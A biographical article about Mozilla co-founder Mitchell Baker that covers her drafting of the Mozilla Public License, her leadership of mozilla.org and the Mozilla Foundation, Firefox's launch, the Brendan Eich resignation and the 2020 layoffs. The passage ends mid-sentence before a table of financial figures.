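# Mitchell Baker: Netscape lawyer, Mozilla co-founder, chair and chief executive

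## Legal training, Netscape and the Mozilla Public License

Mitchell Baker is an American lawyer and technology executive who co-founded Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox web browser. In 1998, as a lawyer at the browser company Netscape, she wrote the licences under which Netscape published its source code. She later ran the open-source project that grew out of that release, chaired the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation, and was twice chief executive of its browser company, the Mozilla Corporation (2005 to 2008 and 2020 to 2024). She left the boards of both organisations in February 2025.

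Baker earned a bachelor's degree in Chinese studies at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1979 and a law degree there in 1987, the year she joined the California bar. From January 1990 to October 1993 she worked on corporate and intellectual property matters at Fenwick & West, a law firm that advises technology companies. She then spent a year as an associate general counsel at the computer maker Sun Microsystems. In November 1994 she became one of the first members of Netscape's legal department, where she handled intellectual property and the legal side of product development.

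Much of this work was software licensing, and it left her with a strong preference for written agreements. In Increment's *Mitchell Baker* (2019), an interview with a magazine for programmers, she grouped contracts, open-source licences and technical specifications together as documents that everyone can look at and agree to. She distrusted spoken agreements on complicated subjects, because two people can hear the same words and understand them differently. She had also encountered free-software licences before the web existed, when clients asked her what the licences obliged them to do and were astonished by her answer.

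### Netscape opens its code

Netscape Communications, founded in 1994, made Navigator, the leading browser of the early web. In 1995 Microsoft released a rival, Internet Explorer, which was free and came with Windows. This made it hard for Netscape to keep charging for Navigator, and by the end of 1997 the company was losing market share and money.

In January 1998 Netscape announced that it would give Navigator away and publish the source code of the next version of Communicator, the software suite that contained the browser. Hamerly, Paquin and Walton (1999), in *Freeing the Source*, an account from inside the company, wrote that Netscape deliberated for months before making the browser free but decided in twenty-four hours to publish the source code. No major software company had done this with a proprietary product before. According to Mozilla's *Netscape Public License FAQ*, Netscape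 hoped that outside programmers would improve Communicator enough to keep it in the lead, and that the code would reach machines and products Netscape lacked the resources to build for.

Source code is the text that programmers write, which a computer translates into the program people run (the executable). Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on under a public licence; "free software" is the older name for nearly the same thing. The owner keeps the copyright, and the licence sets the conditions. Some licences include copyleft, which requires anyone who distributes a changed version to keep it under the same licence. The main problem for Netscape's lawyers was how far that requirement should reach.

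### Why the existing licences would not do

Nobody at Netscape wanted to draft a new licence, according to *Creating the License*, the section on the legal work in the same 1999 account. A team began with existing licences and took advice from visitors including Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, and the publisher Tim O'Reilly.

The BSD licence, from the University of California at Berkeley, lets anyone do almost anything with the code as long as they give credit. Netscape turned it down because a competitor could take the code and improve it without sharing the changes.

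The GNU General Public License (GPL), from the Free Software Foundation, has the opposite effect. Anyone who distributes a program that includes GPL code must release the whole program under the GPL. For Netscape this was close to impossible:

- Communicator contained components from other companies, and Netscape had no right to publish their source.
- It contained cryptographic code whose publication US law restricted. The GPL forbids distribution altogether when a distributor cannot meet both the licence and the law.
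- Netscape's server products shared code with the browser, and Netscape meant to keep the servers closed.

Netscape also feared that other companies would stay away from a project on GPL terms. The Lesser GPL (LGPL), then called the Library GPL, came closest to what Netscape wanted. It lets a closed program use an open library so long as changes to the library stay public. Netscape explained its rejection of the LGPL only with a remark in the FAQ that it had many of the GPL's pitfalls.

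The new licence applies file by file. Any change to a file of the released code, and any new file with released code copied into it, counts as a "modification" and must stay under the licence. A new file that contains none of that code is exempt, even if the licensed files use it. Baker (2010) recalled taking many ideas from version 2 of the GPL, and others from the MIT, BSD and early Apache licences.

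Suppose a company takes an open-source program, edits one of its files, adds one file written from scratch and sells the result. Its duties depend on the licence of the original program:

| Original licence | The edited file | The company's own file |
|---|---|---|
| BSD | May stay secret, with credit to the copyright holder | May stay secret |
| MPL | Source must be open to every recipient of the program, under the MPL | May stay secret, on any terms the company likes |
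| GPL | Source must be open to every recipient, under the GPL | Source must be open to every recipient, under the GPL |

If the company copies a routine out of the edited file into its own file, the MPL applies to that file too. If it keeps the program in-house, it does not have to publish anything under any of the three licenses.

A programmer can apply the file rule without a lawyer. The legal commentary in O'Reilly's *The Mozilla Public License 1.1 (MPL 1.1)* points out a loophole, however: a company can put everything valuable into separate files and profit from the shared code without sharing its own. Netscape knowingly accepted this because it wanted to attract commercial developers, and the public discussion of the draft had shown that programmers who would happily give away a bug fix were less willing to give away a whole new feature.

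### The public draft and the second licence

At first there was only one licence, the Netscape Public License (NPL). Netscape took the unusual step of posting a draft to a public newsgroup on March 5, 1998, and nearly a thousand messages followed. Most of the anger was about the special rights Netscape had kept for itself. On March 11 Jamie Zawinski, a Netscape programmer, told the newsgroup that the message had been "received loud and clear" and promised a rewrite. Netscape posted the revision on March 21 and released the code under the final terms on March 31.

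Netscape's answer was to keep the NPL and add a companion, the Mozilla Public License (MPL), with the same text minus the special rights. The amendments at the end of the NPL, in SPDX's *Netscape Public License v1.0*, reserved three main rights to Netscape:

- For two years it could put NPL code into its other products, such as servers, without opening those products.
- It could license the source of its own branded browser, outsiders' changes included, to other companies on different terms. This right had no time limit, and Netscape could use it to free a customer from the duty to publish changes.
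- It could put back the third-party components that its contracts barred it from publishing, without releasing their source.

The FAQ justified these rights by citing the shared server code and contracts that already required Netscape to supply source code to customers. Critics had also objected to Netscape's power to issue new versions of the licence, but that power stayed in the main text of both licences.

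*Creating the License* describes delight in the newsgroup that a company had listened, but the concession was narrower than that reaction suggests. All the code in the first release was under the NPL, and so was every change to it. A volunteer who fixed a bug in one of Netscape's files still gave Netscape the right to sell that fix on other terms. Only those who wrote new files could avoid this by choosing the MPL. Many contributions in the first months must have been fixes, because the project started with a large existing code base.

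### Patents and copyright

Copyright protects the text of a program, while a patent protects a technique, no matter who writes the code for it. A contributor could therefore give code away under a copyright licence and later demand patent fees from everyone who used it. The 1998 licences prevented this by having Netscape and every contributor grant a patent licence along with the copyright licence. But the licences had no penalty for patent lawsuits, so a company could sue the people who wrote the code and still keep its licence to use it, as long as it followed the other terms.

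Version 1.1 of the MPL, in 1999, added one. Baker (2011), in *Release Candidate for Updated Mozilla Public License, New Module Peers*, credited the idea to her colleague Harvey Anderson and believed it to be the first patent defence clause in any open-source licence. The clause, section 8.2, had two parts:

- If a company sued a contributor and claimed that the contributor's version of the code infringed a patent, the contributor could give it 60 days' notice. Unless the company withdrew the claim or agreed to pay a royalty for its use of the contributor's work, it lost all its rights from that contributor, copyright and patent alike.
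- If the company sued the contributor over some other software or hardware, it lost only the contributor's patent licence. It lost this at once, and retroactively to its first use of the contributor's changes.

The copyright penalty in the first part was meant to help individuals. Mozilla's *Patent Defense Clause* explains that the drafters assumed most developers would have no patents with which to countersue, but would own the copyright in their code. A company that had built a product on that code could not easily do without it. The page also records that some potential contributors disliked the clause, and that patent defence clauses in other licences did not affect the copyright licence.

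The O'Reilly commentary interpreted the MPL's patent grant as covering Netscape's original code only when it stood alone, and warned anyone who combined it with other software. Baker replied, in a note printed with the commentary, that this reading was possibly correct but that she had intended the grant to cover the original code in combination too.

### From three licences to MPL 2.0

Nobody could combine GPL code with code under the 1998 licences in one program, which cut Mozilla off from much of the free-software world. Mozilla eventually relicensed its code so that each recipient could choose between the MPL, the GPL and the LGPL. This removed the NPL and Netscape's special rights under it. By April 2008, Mozilla's *Historical Licensing Documents* listed the NPL as no longer in use for Mozilla code.

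The triple licence was clumsy, with a 35-line notice at the top of each file. The licence also let someone take Mozilla's code under the GPL, improve it and publish the improvements under the GPL alone. Mozilla could not then use those improvements under its own licence terms.

In March 2010 Baker opened a public revision of the MPL, last updated in 1999. She hoped to finish by the end of that year, but version 2.0 came out on January 3, 2012. Villa (2012) presented it in *Announcing Version 2.0 of the Mozilla Public License* as simpler, shorter and compatible with the Apache and GPL licences. A late 2010 draft had already cut the text from 3,702 words to 2,289. The file rule stayed essentially the same, so the company in the example above would have the same duties today.

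Version 2.0 lets someone who combines MPL files with GPL code distribute the MPL files under both licences at once, and the next recipient may then pick either one. Mozilla's *About MPL 2.0* explains that the first distributor must use both because this helps the original project to take the changes back. Authors who do not want their code used this way can opt out with a notice. The new text also dropped the role of "Initial Developer", which Netscape had filled in 1998, and named the Mozilla Foundation as the only body that may publish new versions. Version 2.0 is still current, and most Mozilla software uses it.

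Baker remembered spending March 1998 "frantically drafting" version 1.0 of the MPL, and the O'Reilly commentary calls her the original drafter. Anderson assisted with both early versions and was, in Baker's words, "a key sounding board". The MPL exists as a separate licence because of the newsgroup's objections. Short biographies still tend to credit Baker alone; Increment, for example, introduced her as the author of the original licence.

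Other people did most of the work on version 2.0. Baker was the licence's "module owner", Mozilla's term for the person responsible for part of the project, and she wrote that the revision would not have happened without four colleagues. Luis Villa drafted the text, working on it for a year at Mozilla and then as a volunteer after he joined a law firm. Anderson, by then general counsel of Mozilla's product group, launched the revision. Heather Meeker, an outside attorney, advised on how companies use licences and what goes wrong. Gervase Markham, the only non-lawyer of the four, led the move of Mozilla's code to the new terms. The Open Source Initiative's *Mozilla Releases OSI-Approved MPLv2* also gave Villa much of the credit for the open drafting process.

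### Baker's account of the copyright clause

Baker used the MPL's history as an example of compromise in a February 2025 talk, mainly about open-source AI, at FOSDEM, a yearly conference of open-source developers in Brussels. She said the early licence had a strong copyright protection clause as well as a patent clause, because individual developers rarely own patents but do own the copyright in their work. No other project, she said, had such a copyright clause. She eventually decided that this protection mattered less than letting people combine Mozilla's code with everyone else's, a decision she called "painful".

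The first half of this matches the record. The clause she described can only be the copyright penalty in section 8.2 of MPL 1.1. That penalty came in 1999, and only a patent claim could trigger it.

The second half does not match the text of MPL 2.0. In Mozilla's word-by-word comparison of the two versions, the new clause 5.2 still ends all the rights of a company that sues over patents in the code, including the copyright licence. The penalty became broader. Under version 1.1 the company lost its rights from the contributor it had sued, after a 60-day wait, whereas under version 2.0 it loses its rights from every contributor, even if the party it sued was not one. The revision did remove the part of section 8.2 about unrelated products, but that part had affected only patent licences. Under the Apache licence, a patent suit ends only patent licences.

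Luis Villa (2021) confirmed this reading on a mailing list. Mozilla deliberately made the penalty broad, including copyrights, to protect the whole community of contributors. A large patent owner asked Mozilla to narrow the language before release, and Mozilla declined. Villa knew of one fairly substantial lawsuit that such a clause might have prevented, but he thought it unclear whether the clause made a large practical difference.

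Baker may have been thinking of an earlier draft. The one that Villa announced in September 2010 took its patent language from the Apache licence, and a decision to give up the copyright penalty could date from then. Or she may have been simplifying, because Mozilla did weaken the penalty in practice when it let people take its code under the GPL. Version 2 of the GPL has no clause about patent lawsuits, so a company that chose it under the triple licence avoided section 8.2. The GPL permission in MPL 2.0 leaves a similar way out for code that someone has combined with GPL software. If that is what she meant, she did trade some of the developers' leverage for compatibility, but the clause is still in the licence.

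## Leading the Mozilla project and making it independent

On February 23, 1998, five weeks before it released the browser code, Netscape announced a small team called mozilla.org to run the open-source project. In *History Of Mozilla*, a later talk to Mozilla contributors, Baker said the team had six or eight people. A group of 100 to 150 engineers worked on the same code to build Netscape's commercial browser. Mozilla.org was modeled on Linux, where a central project develops the core of the system and companies make products from it. At first, some people thought mozilla.org should publish only source code, and never a version that ordinary users could run.

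Baker joined the team full time in early 1999, and by February she was its general manager, according to EBSCO's short biography. Her title was "Chief Lizard Wrangler", after the project's mascot, an orange tyrannosaur. In an interview from about 2000, excerpted in Linux Today's *O'Reilly Network*, she described herself as "manager, problem arbitrator, and speaker to suits". Weeks after she started, the team lost its best-known member, Jamie Zawinski. *Key Leader of Netscape's Open Source Effort Resigns* (Afzali, 1999) reported that he resigned just after America Online (AOL) completed its purchase of Netscape, and that he complained the company had grown too big to be creative.

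Baker calls herself a co-founder of Mozilla on her website. For 1998, her claim rests on part-time work. She wrote that she had worked on the licence and on "organizational aspects" since before the project's founding. In her 2005 essay *The Mozilla Project*, she named Zawinski and the programmer Brendan Eich as founders of mozilla.org. Calling her a co-founder of the 1998 project is a little generous, but she has a much stronger claim to have co-founded the independent Mozilla Foundation in 2003, since she planned it and negotiated its launch with AOL.

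### Control of the code

Netscape's management agreed in 1998 that mozilla.org would be in charge of the code. But at first the only people who knew the code well were Netscape employees, who reported to Netscape managers and had a product to ship. Baker was responsible for mozilla.org's policies from 1999, and she had to defend them to those managers.

One policy, code review, required programmers to get a qualified reviewer's approval before adding a change to the shared code, even if Netscape had hired them to write exactly that code. mozilla.org later added "super-review", in which a senior engineer checked that the change fitted the overall design. Managers complained that they could not plan around an unknown wait, and asked for guaranteed turnaround times. Baker refused, because the super-reviewers were also some of the project's most valuable programmers and had their own code to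 write. The two sides settled on a deadline for a first reply, which would include a time estimate for the full review.

Commit rights, the permission to put changes directly into the shared code, caused a harder argument. Companies usually give new programmers this access when they hire them, whereas open-source projects make people earn it. Netscape's managers asked what harm employees could do with it if all their code had already passed two reviews. Baker admitted that she never found a complete answer. But the project's leading engineers insisted that quality would suffer if employees got access automatically, and in 2001 she required them to earn it.

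Netscape also set the release schedule until its Netscape 6 browser was out, then handed control of the schedule to mozilla.org. Before that, Baker and her colleagues repeatedly considered a fork, which means copying the code and developing it separately. Each time they decided against it because they needed Netscape's engineers too much. Some outsiders called them "Netscape stooges" for not forking.

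The worst fights in 1999 and 2000 were about the user interface. AOL made its money from its websites, and its managers wanted buttons and menu items that sent people there. mozilla.org wanted a browser that was good for reaching any site. According to Baker, more people eventually used Mozilla's own version than Netscape's, so mozilla.org was becoming a competitor to Netscape while supplying its technology.

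In the 2005 essay, Baker wrote that basic code review came in "without too much controversy", but in the talk she remembered "immense fights" over it. She may have been more diplomatic in the essay because AOL was probably still a donor to the Foundation when she wrote it. AOL had promised the Foundation money over two years from July 2003.

### The 2001 dismissal

Baker lost her job at Netscape in early September 2001. The Register's *Mozilla chief missing, presumed pink-slipped* (2001) reported on September 6 that AOL appeared to have laid her off, though the publication could get no official response. Netscape then confirmed the layoff. Gross, in *Netscape*, an article for the open-source news site NewsForge, quoted the spokeswoman Catherine Corre, who said the layoff was part of a restructuring in which AOL had cut 1,700 jobs. Corre denied any change of policy towards Mozilla and said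 nobody else in the Mozilla group had lost a job. Gross also noted that a gossip column at the news site CNET had suggested that Netscape fired her.

Baker's first public account matched the company's. In a statement that Webster (2001) excerpted in *MozillaZine* on September 18, she wrote that Netscape had eliminated her position "during the last round of AOL layoffs". She later wrote on her blog that mozilla.org's decisions had caused her to be "fired (technically 'laid off')". In her talk, she said Netscape's managers fired her because they believed that without her they could control the project and use its volunteers as a free workforce for their own product.

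These accounts can both be true, since a company that is cutting 1,700 jobs still has to choose which ones. Three things support Baker's version:

- She was the only person in the Mozilla group to go.
- It happened in the same year as the dispute over commit rights.
- The work of liaising between mozilla.org and Netscape's management continued without her, and eventually went to Chris Hofmann, an engineering manager at Netscape.

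Her colleagues had also seen the danger. Baker recalled meetings at which they discussed what to do if AOL fired them all, whom they would keep if they could pay only one person, and who had the keys to the server room. The conflict was probably at least part of the reason AOL picked her. Baker is the only source for the more specific claim that managers planned to take over the project and exploit the volunteers.

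If AOL ended Baker's employment to remove her as the project's leader, it failed. mozilla.org had no legal existence, so AOL had no formal way to replace her. The engineers still at Netscape continued to follow her, and mozilla.org's website still listed her as manager. She gave up dealing with Netscape's management every day and spent more time as spokeswoman and on companies that wanted to use Mozilla's code.

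She did this as a volunteer for about a year, from a "cold and funky" computer room downstairs in her house. During this period the project released its first real product, Mozilla 1.0, on June 5, 2002. The suite included a browser and an email program. The engineers had decided in late 1998 to replace the old code that draws web pages, and that rewrite had led to others. Baker later judged Mozilla 1.0 a technically excellent program by and for developers, but a poor consumer product.

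### The Mozilla Foundation

On the day AOL dismissed her, Baker had met Mitch Kapor, the designer of the 1980s spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3. In late 2002 he offered her a job at his nonprofit, the Open Source Applications Foundation. She took it part time so she could continue at Mozilla, and his organisation also paid for about one day a week of her Mozilla work.

Mozilla's founders had the idea of a separate legal body in 1998 but put it off until enough volunteers and companies would support one. The release of Mozilla 1.0 led at least one important company to offer help. By the spring of 2003 AOL was also willing. Baker thought AOL was tired of paying for a browser that was not succeeding. AOL had also recently agreed with Microsoft to use Internet Explorer in its own software.

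The Foundation launched on July 15, 2003 (Baker's essay gives July 14). The same day, AOL closed the Netscape browser division and laid off or reassigned most of the developers. A CNET report quoted in Slashdot's *AOL Lays Off 50 Netscape Coders* (2003) put the layoffs at 50. In *Ten years of the Mozilla Foundation*, Baron (2013) recalled that AOL kept him and some others on the payroll until the end of September so they could move the project to its new home.

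In its launch announcement, Mozilla (2003) listed what AOL was giving:

- $2 million in cash, spread over two years
- the Mozilla trademarks and related intellectual property
- the domain names, including mozilla.org
- equipment, which according to Baker included four large servers that ran the whole project

Baker thought the Mozilla name mattered a great deal. Anyone could copy the code under its licence, but she said that starting again without the name "would have been really hard".

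Kapor helped to get these terms. Gervase Markham, a long-time contributor, wrote in a comment on Mozilla's *Milestone* (2013) that Kapor had used his contacts to win the "generous settlement", and Baker said that Kapor "arm wrestled" AOL for the money. Kapor himself gave $300,000, and his nonprofit handled the Foundation's payroll and accounts. He became the Foundation's chairman and Baker its president. Baker became chair later, sometime between August 2005 and January 2008, so the Internet Hall of Fame is wrong to call her the "founding chairperson".

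Some people advised Baker to hire two or three people to keep the machines running and make the $2 million last. Ralph Mellor, who advised clients on software platforms, replied in the newsgroup thread under *The Mozilla Foundation* (Eich, 2003), the announcement signed by Eich and Baker. He asked them to spend only about $250,000 a year, arguing that companies would not build on Mozilla unless they could be sure it would exist in ten years.

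Baker and Eich decided to hire about ten people, which would use up most of the money in two years. They thought a smaller group could keep the project alive but not make it succeed, because the web kept changing and about 80 people were adding code every month. The new staff had one person each for testing, servers and tools, builds and releases, and business development. Two people worked on the engine that draws web pages, a job that had once occupied a good part of a department. The first office, in Mountain View, California, had no running water, so they wheeled a portable dishwasher to the janitor's closet.

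Baker did not want jobs at the Foundation to become the source of all authority in the project. Membership of "mozilla.org staff", the group that had set the project's policies, had gradually become separate from employment at Netscape, and she wanted to keep it separate from employment at the Foundation. But she had no policy for how the two should fit together. Even the lead developers of Firefox and Thunderbird, whom the Foundation paid, were not officially members of mozilla.org staff, and for a time she declined to give new employees mozilla.org email addresses. Baker wrote that she was "not proud of this" as a piece of management.

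### The bet on Firefox

Firefox began around 2001 as a side project of five or six people, some of them Netscape employees working in their spare time. They disliked the bulky Mozilla suite and wanted a simple browser that a family could use. They named it Phoenix, then Firebird, but a software company objected to the first name and an open-source database project objected to the second. They renamed it Firefox in February 2004.

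When the Foundation started, the suite was its only finished product, but the Foundation hired nobody to work specifically on it. It hired one lead developer for Firefox and one for Thunderbird, a new email program. Volunteers and a few employees maintained the suite. Baker called this "a scary bet". If Firefox had been a year late, the Foundation could have run out of money with an ageing product and nobody assigned to it.

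Firefox 1.0 came out on November 9, 2004, after eight million people had downloaded a preview version. It benefited from Internet Explorer's weaknesses. Microsoft had almost no competition and had done little to improve its browser, and in the summer of 2004 a series of attacks exploited the browser's security flaws. The Foundation had no normal advertising budget, so volunteers promoted Firefox on a website called Spread Firefox. Ten thousand of them paid for a two-page advertisement in the *New York Times*, which ran on December 16.

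In her talk Baker recalled that the target was 10 million downloads in 30 days and that Firefox reached it in 10. Reports from the time describe a slower start. Webster (2004), in *PC Pro*, relayed a count of 4,275,712 after just over a week. Neowin's *Mozilla Celebrates 10 Million Firefox Downloads* reported that 10 million had taken 31 days, and that the Foundation had expected it to take 100. Firefox therefore reached the target in about a third of the expected time, as she remembered, but both of her day counts were too low by a factor of about three.

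Firefox downloads had passed 25 million by February 16, 2005, and reached 100 million by October. Downloads overstate the number of users, because people download new versions, or try a program and stop using it. MIT Technology Review's *By the People* reported roughly 100 million downloads and about 40 million regular users. The Foundation had hoped for 10 percent of the browser market within a year of the launch, and by August 2005 Firefox was close to that.

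### The first search money

Firefox had a built-in search box, and the Foundation made agreements with Google and Yahoo that earned it money from searches people made in the browser. Baker said that Mozilla made the deals because people wanted to search, and that the money turned out "after the fact" to be what sustained it. But in the same talk she said that the Foundation had hoped for enough revenue to pay its ten or twelve employees, so it had wanted an income from the start, even though the amount was a surprise.

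She also remembered a cheque for about $3 million in December 2004, as much as the Foundation had previously had in a year. The accounts she published later make this plausible, though they give only annual totals and cannot confirm a single payment. Total revenue was $2.4 million in 2003 and $5.8 million in 2004, so the cheque would have been about half of the year's income. In 2005 revenue rose to $52.9 million, most of it from search, while the Foundation and its new company together spent $8.2 million. This left Mozilla with a large reserve two years after Baker and Eich had worried about paying ten people.

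### Why Mozilla set up a company

The money created a legal problem, because US law exempts nonprofits from tax for their public purpose but limits how they may earn money. Baker wrote in August 2005 that the rules were reasonably clear for museums and universities but not for a charity that distributed consumer software, so it was hard to know which deals the Foundation could make. In 2019 she told Increment that Mozilla had wanted to avoid "a fight with the IRS", the US tax authority.

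On August 3, 2005, the Foundation therefore announced the Mozilla Corporation, a company that pays tax and can do business more freely. Frank Hecker, who had chaired the committee that advised the board, explained in *The Mozilla Foundation reorganization* (Hecker, 2005) why the Foundation did not choose something simpler. If Mozilla sold shares in an ordinary company, he argued, nothing would guarantee that the profits served the public, even though volunteers had created much of the value. If it refused all commercial deals, it would lose money that could pay for the work. The Corporation was a compromise. It has no outside investors or stock options, and the Foundation ruled out selling it or listing it on the stock market.

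This is how the two bodies divided the work in August 2005:

| | Mozilla Foundation | Mozilla Corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Tax-exempt nonprofit | Taxable company, wholly owned by the Foundation |
| Work | Source code, project policies, relations among contributors | Firefox and Thunderbird, marketing, business deals |
| Expected staff | Three or four | About 30 |
| Directors | Mitch Kapor, Mitchell Baker, Brendan Eich, Brian Behlendorf, Joichi Ito | Mitchell Baker, Christopher Blizzard, Reid Hoffman |

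As the only shareholder, the Foundation has the final say over the Corporation, including who sits on its board. Baker often explained that the Corporation serves its shareholder as any other company does, but that its shareholder wants a healthy web rather than a financial return.

The Foundation and the Corporation were less separate than their legal structure suggests. The Corporation had most of the employees and took over the search deals. Baker ran it and sat on both boards, and Eich, its chief technical officer, was also a director of the Foundation. So two of the Foundation's five directors, who were responsible for overseeing the Corporation, worked for it. The Foundation later added two outside directors, Bob Lisbonne and Carl Malamud, which reduced the share to two of seven. The overlap helped keep a young company close to its purpose, but it also meant that Baker helped oversee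 her own work.

### Baker's first term as chief executive

Mozilla (2005) introduced Baker as the Corporation's president, and she was its chief executive until January 2008. Mozilla grew quickly during her term. Teams took over areas that had each been one employee's responsibility, and Firefox 2 came out in 37 languages at once. By the end of 2007 Firefox had about 125 million users. Internet News' *Mozilla 'Chief Lizard Wrangler' Gives Way to Lilly* (2008) put the latest revenue figure at $66.8 million, most of it from Google.

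On January 7, 2008, Mozilla announced that John Lilly would take over as chief executive. He had co-founded a software company, Reactivity, before joining Mozilla in 2005, and had been the Corporation's chief operating officer since August 2006. In *Mozilla Corporation CEO and Chairman*, Baker (2008) explained that she and Lilly were both spending much of their time on the same work, such as budgets, staffing and product schedules. She had asked herself what she was doing that someone else could do at least as well, and concluded that Lilly would be the better chief executive from then on.

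She wanted to use Firefox's success to change the rest of the industry. Her goals included improving the process for setting web standards, giving people control over their data, and encouraging other organisations that serve the public but rely on business income. She admitted that she had no detailed plans for any of this. Her post is the main evidence for why she stepped down. Internet News reported no dispute behind the change, although Firefox 3 was running late.

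Baker remained a full-time employee of the Corporation, chaired both its board and the Foundation's, and was still Chief Lizard Wrangler. She expected to advise Lilly on fewer subjects than before, and to be "quite vocal" on the ones she cared about most.

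## Chair of Mozilla and chief executive from 2020

For almost twelve years after January 2008, Baker chaired Mozilla while other people ran the Corporation. In 2007 she had written the Mozilla Manifesto, which set out what she wanted the organisation to stand for.

### The Manifesto and its addendum

The Manifesto, which Mozilla (2007) still treats as the guide to all its work, has ten principles. They describe the internet as a global public resource that must remain open and accessible and enrich individuals' lives. Security and privacy "must not be treated as optional", and people must be able to shape their own experience online. Other principles favour open-source software, shared technical standards and open community decision-making. Under the ninth, business involvement is welcome, but commercial profit should be balanced with public benefit.

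Mozilla's own obligations are in a pledge that covers all its organisations. It promises to:

- build open-source technology and communities that support the principles
- make great consumer products that do the same
- use its code, trademarks, money and reputation to keep the internet an open platform
- promote ways of creating economic value for the public benefit
- argue for the principles in public and within the industry

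The pledge has no numbers or deadlines, so it is hard to tell whether Mozilla has broken it. But it commits Mozilla to making products, so Mozilla could not honour it by campaigning alone.

On March 29, 2018, two days before the project's twentieth anniversary, Baker announced an addendum in a post for Mozilla (2018). The Manifesto's web page now dates it to 2017, but her post presented it as new that day. It commits Mozilla to an internet that:

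- includes all the peoples of the earth, whatever their demographic characteristics
- promotes civil discourse, human dignity and individual expression
- elevates critical thinking, reasoned argument, shared knowledge and verifiable facts
- helps diverse communities work together for the common good

The 2007 principles are mostly about who controls the internet, while the addendum is about how people treat each other on it. Baker discussed the change with TechRadar after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. She wanted Mozilla to build prototypes and show "how something else is possible".

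Her example in the 2019 interview with Increment was Facebook Container, a Firefox add-on that limits how Facebook can track people on other websites. She called it Mozilla's fastest-growing add-on. It serves the 2007 privacy principle better than it serves any of the 2018 commitments, because a browser can block a tracker but has little influence over how people argue on someone else's website.

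### Brendan Eich's eleven days

Gary Kovacs succeeded John Lilly as chief executive in 2010 and left the job in 2013. On March 24, 2014, Mozilla appointed Brendan Eich, who had led the project with Baker since the Netscape years. Baker supported the choice. She thought Eich was uniquely able to lead the industry at a time of mass surveillance by governments and companies.

Eich had donated to the campaign for Proposition 8, a 2008 ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California. The *Los Angeles Times* reported the donation in 2012. Mozilla's *FAQ on CEO Resignation* (2014) gives a day-by-day account of the protests that followed his appointment. They began with blog posts the next day and grew into a petition for his resignation. On March 31 the dating site OkCupid asked its users to boycott Mozilla's products. Eich resigned on April 3.

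In *The Last Two Weeks*, a memo to Mozilla's contributors, Baker (2014) explained how she had handled the crisis. Her overriding rule was that Eich must be free to stay true to his beliefs. She and Eich both published posts about inclusiveness on March 26, but people replied that they wanted to hear more from him. Advisers warned that calling his views a private matter would probably not end the controversy. On March 29, Baker took the one step that did not require Eich's involvement and declared Mozilla's support for marriage equality. Eich spoke to the national press on April 1 and called Baker the same day to say he was going to resign.

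She supported that decision too. Employees were spending whole days answering angry messages and violent threats, and she saw no way to protect them while the protests were still growing. She tried to find Eich another role at Mozilla until he, in her words, "became frustrated with me".

Many people believed that Mozilla had fired Brendan Eich. Mozilla denied it, saying that the board had not asked him to go and had offered him another senior post. Fewer than ten employees had called for his resignation, and none of them reported to him directly. Baker told the news site Re/code that leaving was Eich's decision, though he had faced "pressure from all sides", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla CEO Brendan Eich steps down after controversy over gay marriage views* (2014). Eich said he could not be an effective leader "under the present circumstances". Mozilla, Baker and Eich all described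 a resignation, but none of them addressed how long the board would have backed him if he had stayed and the boycotts had continued.

Three directors of the Corporation had also left around the time of Eich's appointment. Mozilla said two of them, Kovacs and Ellen Siminoff, had already planned to leave. It denied that the third, Lilly, had left over Eich's beliefs but gave no other reason.

Baker wrote in the memo that she and Eich should have foreseen the reaction. The donation had been public for two years. She still thought the marriage equality statement was right, but she had made the decision herself, without the community discussion that contributors expected, and it surprised them. Mozilla later had to explain that the statement represented the Foundation and the Corporation, and that contributors did not have to agree with it.

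Mozilla's executives reported directly to Baker after Eich left, and she led the search for his successor. Chris Beard got the job and held it until the end of 2019.

### The failed move into phones

Mozilla's largest project of these years was Firefox OS, an operating system for cheap smartphones that ran web pages as apps. The first phones went on sale in 2013, and Mozilla gave up on phones at the end of 2015. In 2019 Baker told Increment that Mozilla's "first big product effort didn't succeed" in mobile. She said that Mozilla, like Microsoft and Nokia, could not overcome the duopoly of Google and Apple.

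The comparison is fair, since Microsoft had far more money than Mozilla and also failed. But it also raises the question of why Mozilla expected to succeed. Engineers were working on the phone system instead of improving the browser while Google's Chrome was taking Firefox's users. Baker was not chief executive then, but she chaired the organisation that decided to build the phone system.

### The layoffs of 2020

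Baker became interim chief executive when Beard left. In mid-January 2020, Mozilla laid off about 70 people. Frederic Lardinois of TechCrunch, in a report excerpted in *Mozilla Layoffs* (2020), wrote that the final number could be higher because Mozilla had not yet settled the cuts in Britain and France. In an internal memo, Baker blamed the layoffs on the slow arrival of new products that would earn money.

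The board confirmed her as chief executive in April. By then the pandemic had begun, and Mozilla had stopped hiring, reduced a wellness payment to staff and cancelled its company-wide meeting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla lays off 250 staff as its revenue dries up* (2020). On August 11 Baker announced that about 250 more people would be laid off. The Corporation had employed about 1,000 people in 2018. If it was still that size at the start of 2020, the two rounds of layoffs cut nearly a third of its staff.

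In an email quoted by Gizmodo (2020), Baker told employees that the cuts were "not, not, not" a reflection on the people leaving. They would receive at least their base salary and health benefits until the end of the year, plus bonuses.

In her public post for Mozilla (2020), Baker gave two reasons. The pandemic had significantly reduced revenue, which made the 2020 plan unworkable, and she thought Mozilla had the wrong structure for creating products beyond the browser. The second reason predated the pandemic. The original 2020 plan had already included new products and an adjustment of Mozilla's finances, and the January layoffs came before the pandemic had affected the business.

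Mozilla had $834 million in cash and investments at the end of 2020 (Mozilla Foundation, 2022), so it was not about to run out of money either. Baker could have used some of this to keep more staff, but she was trying to change what Mozilla spent its income on and to avoid living off its savings.

Baker's plan promised a new focus on technology, but the cuts included all the engineers working on Servo, an experimental engine for drawing web pages. In *Goodbye Mozilla*, Rouget described losing his job with the rest of the Servo engineers after 17 years at Mozilla, five of them as a volunteer. He had built a Servo browser for Microsoft's HoloLens 2 headset.

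She also promised a new focus on community, but Mozilla reduced its work with outside developers. In *An Update on MDN Web Docs* (2020), Mozilla announced that it was pausing support for its sponsorship of developer events, its programming blog and Tech Speakers, a programme for volunteers who gave talks. It kept the core engineering team for MDN, its widely used reference site for web programmers.

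### Revenue and users

Baker wrote in the August post that "the old model where everything was free has consequences". Mozilla hoped to earn more from subscriptions, such as a paid VPN (a service that hides a user's internet address), and from advertising. The Mozilla Foundation's *Independent Auditors’ Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2022 and 2023 give the results for the whole organisation:

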